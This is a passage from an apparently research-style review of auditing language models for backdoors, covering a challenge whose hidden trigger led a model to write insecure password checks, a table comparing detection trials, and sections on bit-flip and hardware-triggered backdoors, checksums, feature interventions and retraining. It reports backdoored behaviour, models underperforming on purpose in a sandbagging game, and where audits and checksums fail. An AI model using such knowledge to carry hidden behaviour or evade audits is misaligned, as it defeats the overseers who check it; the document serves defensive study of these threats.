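Some participants were confident in answers that differed from the organisers'. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* reports that the first large model wrote insecure password checks after a system prompt such as "Current year: 2025." The effect was repeatable and sensitive to punctuation, but "Hello." also produced it. The real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving all three large models, which conflicts with the organisers' count.

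The table compares the main trials by what the auditors had and what they found.

| Trial | Access | What the auditors knew | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, probes | Activations | Neither trigger nor behaviour when building the probe | AUROC above 99% | Covered by AUROC |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, rebuilt probes | Activations | Neither trigger nor behaviour when building the probe | AUROC 0.40 to 0.74 | Covered by AUROC |
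| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | Kind of behaviour, in the last step | 41 of 47 backdoors | 0 of 13 models |
| Hughes and colleagues | Weights | Behaviour | 42% of triggers | Many other tokens also worked |
| Minder and colleagues | Activations of both versions | That fine-tuning had taken place | Broad purpose for 91% of 33 models | Little trace of ordinary chat training |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Prompts only | That a hidden behaviour existed | 58% of investigations | All models had a hidden behaviour |
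| Taylor and colleagues, before training | Activations and a weaker honest model | Kind of behaviour | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |

The rates are not directly comparable, because recovering an exact trigger is harder than naming a topic. Still, results were strongest on models whose builders did not try to defeat the method, and weakest in the only trial in the table with an active opponent.

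### What auditors can do, and what it costs

Auditors should inspect the layers and positions where a trigger forms as well as the output. Removing trigger features in early layers largely stopped the backdoor in one Gaperon model, but removing them in the last layer of another did not. Anthropic's signal was strongest near the middle layers, so inspecting a single layer is not enough. The main difficulty is storage. Saving the residual stream at all 32 layers of a model with 4,096 dimensions takes about 260 kilobytes per token in a 16-bit format, or 260 gigabytes for a million tokens. Inspection will still miss the trigger if none of those tokens comes close to it.

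The OneFlip attack altered only one bit, so a small weight change is not evidence that a model is safe. If a model should be identical to a trusted original, an auditor can compare the files bit by bit with very little computation. This fails when there is no trusted original, or when legitimate fine-tuning has changed every weight, because the malicious change is then one among billions.

Checking the file is also not enough if an attacker can alter memory while the model is running, as Li and colleagues assume. The operator can recompute a checksum, a short code that depends on every weight, and compare it with the value from the trusted file. When a standard model serves a single user, it reads nearly all its weights once for each token, so a check after every thousand tokens would add about 0.1 per cent to the memory traffic, plus the computation for the checksum. This check cannot detect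 a backdoor that was already in the trusted file, and an attacker who can also change the stored checksum can defeat it.

The hardware-triggered backdoors of Möller and colleagues are a reason to test a model on the hardware that will run it, with the same number format and batch size. The auditor has to repeat the tests for each configuration in use, and will still miss most backdoors of this kind, because each affects only a few chosen images that the test set is unlikely to include. The tests are most useful when the model's owner knows which inputs an attacker would care about.

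Auditors need to confirm suspicious features by intervening on them, since Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but had almost no influence on the output. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why auditors should both strengthen and suppress features. Strengthening one feature produced wrong sentiment labels on 89 per cent of clean prompts, but suppressing it did nothing to stop the triggered behaviour. Suppressing a different feature reduced that behaviour by 96 per cent.

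Each such test requires generating and grading a batch of answers for every feature and strength. An auditor can test suppression only on prompts that activate the backdoor, and may not have any. The features also transferred poorly to a backdoor made by editing weights directly, where the most effective feature reduced the attack success rate by only 42 per cent.

When detection is impossible, light retraining may remove a backdoor without revealing it, as it did with most of the hardware-triggered backdoors. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Examples from other tasks did not, so the retraining data must cover the situation in which the hidden behaviour appears. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

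Retraining is least reliable when the new data don't contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier sleeper agents that kept their backdoors through standard safety training, and adversarial training that made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better removal with a specialised form of adversarial training that alters internal activations and does not require the trigger. Either kind of retraining produces a new model, so the owner must retest its accuracy and safety.
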